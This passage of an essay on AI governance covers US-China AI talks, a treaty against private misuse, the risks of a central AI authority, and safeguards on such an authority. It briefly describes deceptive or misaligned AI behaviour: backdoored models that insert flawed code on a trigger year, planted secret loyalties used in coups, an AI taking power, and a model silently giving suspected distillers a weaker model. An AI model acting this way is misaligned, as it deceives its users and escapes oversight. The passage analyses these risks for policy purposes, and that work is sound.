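Advanced chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because more than a dozen countries mine uranium and far fewer can make the most advanced chips. The nuclear comparison is therefore most useful while training takes thousands of chips. It is little help in controlling model weights that people have already copied.

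### Where US-China talks stand

As of early December 2026, the United States and China are talking about AI but have announced no joint limits on who can build it. In September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due by November. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while Beijing's text uses the term "AI".

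The planned US-China channel for AI incidents could help after an attack has begun. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says it might cover deliberate attacks using AI as well as accidents. Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state media outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This is closer to what preventing misuse requires, but comparing tests doesn't oblige anyone to withhold a model that fails. No outcome from the November round appears to be public.

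Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks, while Trump opposed global rules that could hold AI back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement might reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it does not address private attackers.

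The new American chip rule, announced three days before the meeting, shows how far apart the United States and China are on compute. China's government opposes it and has threatened countermeasures. The countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and The Straits Times reported that the two leaders were likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Chris McGuire, a former American official, told a panel that September's limited results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

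### Does preventing private misuse need a world government?

States have already cooperated, without creating a world government, to keep weapons of mass destruction from private groups. In 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to ban private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to control the materials for making them. Governments hostile to one another could vote for it because none of them wanted terrorists to have such weapons. Many countries have been slow to carry it out, and no inspectors enforce it.

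A similar agreement on AI could require every state to screen DNA orders, record large chip sales and test models before anyone publishes their weights. States could keep competing over everything else. The United States and China would find this much easier to accept than a halt to their own projects, because it would restrain people they both fear. Open weights would be the most difficult part, since a ban on publishing dangerous models would also reduce Chinese companies' influence abroad.

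Such an agreement can work despite a few careless countries as long as attackers need something that only careful countries can supply. If attackers need thousands of advanced chips, the cooperation of the chip-making countries may be enough. But if they need only a downloaded model and ordinary laboratory supplies, a single country's refusal could be disastrous.

A world government could overrule a country that refused to act, but it would still have to find the attacker. National governments have full authority over their own territory, yet they cannot prevent every murder. The case for a world government therefore also depends on attackers being safe mainly in countries that refuse to act, and on neither trade pressure nor help with the cost persuading those governments to act. If a government is willing to police its laboratories but lacks the money or skill, other countries could send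 equipment and inspectors without taking it over.

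## The dangers of centralised control

An authority strong enough to stop every private attacker would also be strong enough to oppress everyone else. Its rulers might use their monopoly to stay in power, or a small group might seize it from them. Its mistakes might go uncorrected because it would have no rivals. Officials might use its surveillance against new targets, and a thief might steal its most dangerous AI.

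### Why a world tyranny might last

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether past tyrannies fell because tyranny is unstable or because their rulers were unlucky. He looks at totalitarian governments, which try to remake how people live and think. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, and Caplan sees every reason to think Hitler would otherwise have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even though millions starved under them.

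The Soviet and Chinese regimes softened when new leaders took over. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Conditions were comparatively good by then, so Caplan doubts that failure forced the reforms. He thinks the new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice so many lives and so much wealth, partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide the outside world from its officials, as North Korea does, but then it learns little from other countries and may fall so far behind that they can overthrow it.

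A world state would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no freer country to envy, and it could stagnate without a rival overtaking it. Technology might also solve the problem of succession. Caplan mentions brain scans that reveal officials' secret doubts, and medicine that keeps a dictator alive indefinitely. He was writing before modern AI, which might let a ruler leave behind systems that keep enforcing his orders after he dies.

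Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least 1,000 more. His estimate rises to 25 per cent if the number of countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1 per cent if the number doesn't fall. In a post on Econlib (2008), he warns that people who want a world government to prevent catastrophes could help bring about this greater threat.

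Caplan admits that the numbers involve guesswork, and the evidence behind them is thin. He counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation, and nobody has ever observed a world state. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that a world government would probably start out democratic, but that if it decayed, no free country would be left to provide a way out.

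Caplan also doubted that one country could conquer the world through a breakthrough in AI, because others would copy it too soon. The short lag of open-weight models behind the leading models supports his view for now. But central control aims to stop others from copying dangerous AI, and if it succeeded, it would remove this obstacle to conquest. His figures favour a treaty among independent states over a world government, since a treaty need not reduce the number of countries.

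### How AI could make a coup easier

A dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

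Secrecy would also become easier. If a hypothetical plot needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004 per cent. If AI replaces all but ten of them, the chance of secrecy rises to about 90 per cent.

Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state or a company's chief executive might openly replace staff with AI that obeys only him. Someone who trains the AI might give it a secret loyalty, which could spread through the army and civil service as they adopt the AI. Or a few people inside a leading project might have sole access to AI that is extremely good at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

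Hidden behaviour of this kind is possible, at least in a simple form. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. An inspector therefore could not assume that a model was safe because it behaved well, though the experiment doesn't show that anyone could plant a loyalty subtle enough to support a coup.

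A single world project would make sole access more dangerous, because nobody outside it would have comparable AI to detect or resist a coup. With several projects, more people could attempt a coup, but each group of plotters would face others with similar AI.

For some time, plotters will still need people to hold streets and buildings, since software can't do that without robots. The plotters would also have to trust their AI, because a badly aligned system might take power for itself once they had removed the people who could check it.

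### Mistakes without a rival

Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan blames such failures partly on the concentration of power and partly on fear, because in a totalitarian state a person who brings bad news can look disloyal. He concludes that totalitarianism makes other catastrophes more likely, though he notes that Stalin got nuclear weapons remarkably fast by putting them ahead of everything else. A central AI authority might likewise be very good at stopping the attacks it expected but miss others.

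Even a democratic authority would lose the benefit of comparison. Ten countries that regulate AI differently can see which rules work, but if they all follow one authority, a bad rule may survive because nobody has tried a better one.

Competition also lets customers switch to another company's AI. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it used a weaker model to answer requests that looked like distillation attempts, without telling the user. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that AI researchers objected, and that Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible on 11 June 2026. The next day, Amazon alerted the White House to a way round Fable's safeguards. The export-control order that followed led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos, but its customers could still use other companies' models. If one authority had run the only advanced AI,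 the same order would have cut off everyone, including people defending hospitals and power grids.

### Security powers that find new targets

In *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, points out that there really were Soviet spies in America during Senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt for communists, and that the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance in 2013. In hindsight, he writes, people realised that the loss of freedom wasn't worth it. He therefore wants society to use evidence to judge both the risks of AI and the safeguards against them. He thinks that trying for perfect safety would fail and that people would lose liberty as a result.

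The agency's collection of Americans' telephone records supports his point about evidence. In 2014 an official oversight board said it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Powers can also be used for purposes far removed from the original one. In 2008 a council in Poole, England, secretly watched a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. The council used a surveillance law better known for its use against terrorism and serious crime.

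An AI authority could expand beyond its original purpose in the same way. Officials who track large chip purchases to find terrorists would also learn which newspapers, opposition parties and foreign firms were building AI systems. If AI read everyone's messages to look for plans to make a virus, officials could use it to look for plans to hold a protest just by changing its instructions.

Barak's examples are limited because the threats in them could not have ended civilisation. People could later judge the surveillance excessive because they would have survived with or without it. The history shows that governments abuse security powers, but also that a country with a free press and working courts can take some of those powers back. The Senate censured McCarthy in 1954, and Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015. A country under a permanent monopoly on AI might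 lose the ability to do this.

Barak concludes that nobody, including AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. He credits America's success to checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents. He also doubts that centralised means can lead to a decentralised future.

### One lock to break

Putting all the most capable AI in one place gives thieves fewer targets. If, for illustration, each project had a 2 per cent chance a year of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft over ten years would be about 64 per cent with five projects and 18 per cent with one. A single project could probably also afford better security.

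But the consequences could be worse, because a society that has relied on keeping the AI secret may have neglected its other defences, and outsiders will have nothing comparable with which to respond. An insider may also be able to misuse the AI without breaking in.

The authority's surveillance records would also attract thieves. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel agency, including answers to questions about mental health, debts and drug use. A worldwide register of chips, biologists and suspected terrorists would be even more useful to a hostile state, and an attacker could use it to find out whom the police were watching.

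### Is it a choice between regulation and distribution?

According to The Tribune, the investor Gavin Baker argued in August 2026 that distributing AI widely might address its risks better than concentrating it through regulation. Amodei replied on 15 August that this was a "false choice". His reply depends on claims about what regulation does and what would happen without it.

On regulation, Amodei argues that fair institutions can spread power. He compares them to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice. He also wants rules that weigh most heavily on the leading companies, and cites California's SB 53, an AI safety law that he says exempts companies below a $500 million threshold.

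*Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports Amodei's view that AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because models improve as developers spend more resources on them. Open weights help somewhat, but they shift power to whoever has the most chips. Amodei does not expect this to leave only one or a few companies (Fortune, 2026).

His point about chips is a serious problem for Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument. One downloaded copy may be enough to advise someone making a weapon, but it isn't enough to compete with a company that can run a million copies. Publishing weights therefore spreads the ability to attack more evenly than it spreads power.

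Amodei's reply is less useful against Barak, who also thinks concentration may be the default but says people can still choose how to distribute the results. Amodei is defending tests and rules that would leave companies, including the one he runs, in business and competing. Even if he is right about those, it doesn't follow that a world authority would be safe.

### Weighing tyranny against misuse

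A calculation with invented numbers shows what people are disagreeing about. Suppose that without central control there is a 10 per cent chance of an irreversible catastrophe from malicious use. Control cuts this to 2 per cent but adds a 5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. If the catastrophe counts as 1 unit of harm and tyranny as r units, the expected harm is 0.10 without control and 0.02 + 0.05r with it. Control is better if

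0.02 + 0.05r < 0.10

which means r < 1.6. Tyranny must be less than 1.6 times as bad as the catastrophe. The table changes the inputs, which are all still invented.

| Assumption | Misuse without control | Misuse with control | Added risk of tyranny | Control is better if tyranny is less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 2% | 5% | 1.6 times as bad |
| Attack is much easier than defence | 50% | 10% | 5% | 8 times as bad |
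| Society is already well defended | 2% | 1% | 5% | 0.2 times as bad |
| Most attackers evade the controls | 10% | 8% | 5% | 0.4 times as bad |
| AI is already concentrated without control | 10% | 2% | 2% | 4 times as bad |
| Strong safeguards limit the rulers | 10% | 2% | 1% | 8 times as bad |

Two people can agree that tyranny would be terrible and still reach opposite conclusions about central control. Zuckerberg expects defenders to win if everyone has AI, so he is close to the third row. Someone who expects a cheap weapon with no defence is in the second row. Amodei's claim about computing power belongs in the fifth, because if private companies could become tyrants anyway, public control adds less to the risk of tyranny.

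They may also disagree about r. Scott Alexander thought losing constitutional government would be minor compared with human extinction, which makes r much less than 1. Caplan writes that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, so r could be greater than 1. The value of r depends partly on how cruel the tyranny would be and whether it would last forever, since people could still recover after a horrifying thousand years of oppression.

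The calculation leaves out some harms, such as milder abuses of power and lost scientific progress. It also treats the two disasters as separate, although a government that punishes people for reporting bad news might be worse at preventing an attack.

### The case for concentrated power

If attack is far easier than defence, each additional person who holds the most capable AI might destroy everyone else. Suppose, as another invented example, that each holder has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of using an unstoppable weapon. Over 50 years, the chance that someone uses it is about 5 per cent with one holder, 10 per cent with two and almost 100 per cent with 1,000. Supporters of concentration conclude that a central authority must get the AI first and stop everyone else from building it.

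"Open Access or Central Control" adds that most people might still live well under a central authority. The authority could let everyone use AI for medicine, education and business while blocking dangerous uses. If AI made goods extremely cheap, a few slightly generous rulers could give everyone a comfortable life at little cost to themselves.

The argument about numbers is strong if its assumption is true, but it supports having a few holders more clearly than having one. Going from 1,000 holders to two removes most of the risk, and going from two to one removes only another five percentage points. Caplan guesses that a single world state would add about 25 percentage points to the risk of lasting totalitarianism, though his guesses cover a much longer period.

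The promise of comfort is much weaker. According to Caplan, past totalitarian rulers needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest mainly to change how people behaved. A ruler like that could feed everyone cheaply and still imprison dissenters. He would also have less reason to keep workers and soldiers content if AI had replaced most of them.

### What could restrain a central authority

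People have tried most kinds of safeguard on other powerful institutions, but hardly any on a central AI authority.

| Safeguard | Where people have tried it | Progress for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Divided authority | Separate branches of government, missile launches | Designs on paper |
| Outside auditors | Company accounts, nuclear sites | Outsiders test some companies' models |
| Expiry dates | Roman dictatorships, American surveillance laws | On paper for a central authority |
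| AI that refuses its owners | Partial attempts at AI companies | No convincing test against an owner who can retrain the model |
| Monitoring that reveals only violations | Bomb-sniffing dogs | Research and prototypes |

**Divided authority.** Launching an American land-based nuclear missile takes at least two officers, but the president alone can order the launch. This protects against a rogue officer much better than against a rogue president. An AI authority would need to divide the power to give orders as well as the power to carry them out, for example by requiring several countries to approve any change to the model's training.

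In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes a technical version of this for a network of AI systems that he is helping to build. Many machines would each hold an encrypted piece of the part that chooses the next step of reasoning. They could work out the step together without any machine holding the whole part, so a thief would have to corrupt many of them at once. Goertzel acknowledges that someone could imitate the system by recording its outputs, and that one carelessly kept log could expose everything. The machines' owners could also agree to do something harmful. The design has not yet been implemented, and he has an obvious interest in promoting it.

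**Outside auditors.** Amodei supports a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. Auditors can become too close to those they check. Arthur Andersen, for example, approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Auditors of a secret AI project would also need to understand systems more capable than their own tools, and would need someone outside the project who could act on their findings.

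An expiry date on emergency powers forces a debate about renewing them, but it works only if the authority that holds them can't ignore it. Roman dictators traditionally held office for no more than six months, but the general Sulla became dictator with no time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The US Congress put expiry dates on some of the surveillance powers it created after the September 2001 attacks, then renewed them several times before they lapsed in 2020. Lawmakers could tie the expiry date of AI controls to progress on defences, so that the controls don't end while an attack is still easy.

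**AI that refuses its owners.** Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, even when heads of state or the developers' own executives ask. Anthropic's published principles for Claude already prohibit it from helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But whoever controls the weights can train the refusal away, as attackers do with open-weight models, so this safeguard depends on no one person or group having sole control over training. Barak supports building such limits into models but says that a model's personality can't replace the democratic process.

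#### Monitoring that reveals only violations

In a 2018 talk, Garfinkel said that too much surveillance can lead to authoritarianism and too little to catastrophe, and looked for ways to get more of its benefits without more of its drawbacks. He argues that more automated policing might make privacy easier to protect, though he grants that automation has frightening aspects. He gives the example of a police officer who sees people's medicines and letters because he opens every bag to look for bombs. If a bomb-sniffing dog checks the bags first, the officer needs to open only the ones it barks at.

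*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) calls the general idea "structured transparency". It means deciding in advance who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it, then building a system that enforces those rules. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) considers how it could apply to AI.

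Suppose inspectors want to know whether any training run in a data centre is above a legal limit. Trask and colleagues' framework has five parts, which would work as follows:

- **Input privacy.** A program checks encrypted records of the chips' activity, so the inspectors never see the company's data or weights.
- **Output privacy.** The inspectors get only a yes or a no, and can't use the answers to work out the company's secrets.
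- **Input verification.** They get proof that the records came from the real chips.
- **Output verification.** They get proof that the program did the right calculation.
- **Flow governance.** Neither the company nor the inspectors can change the rules alone.

This would reduce what Trask and colleagues call the bundling problem, where proving one fact means revealing others, as when a driving licence shows your address though you only need to prove your age. It would also reduce the need for a trusted inspector who sees everything and whom somebody else must watch. But computing on encrypted data can be slow, and in 2020 the field still lacked software for general use. The records also can't reveal chips that a company has hidden elsewhere.

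*Security without Dystopia* presents structured transparency as a way to avoid choosing between invasive surveillance and vulnerability. This is plausible for data centres, where inspectors have only a few precise questions, but harder in private homes, where a monitor would have to distinguish a weapons laboratory from an unusual hobby. Even if the monitor reported only suspected violations, false alarms could lead police to search thousands of innocent people's homes, as they could with Bostrom's tags.

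Structured transparency also doesn't determine what should count as a violation. A government could train a sniffer dog to find banned books, and everything else in the bag would still stay private. Changes to what the monitor reports would therefore need approval from people the government can't dismiss.
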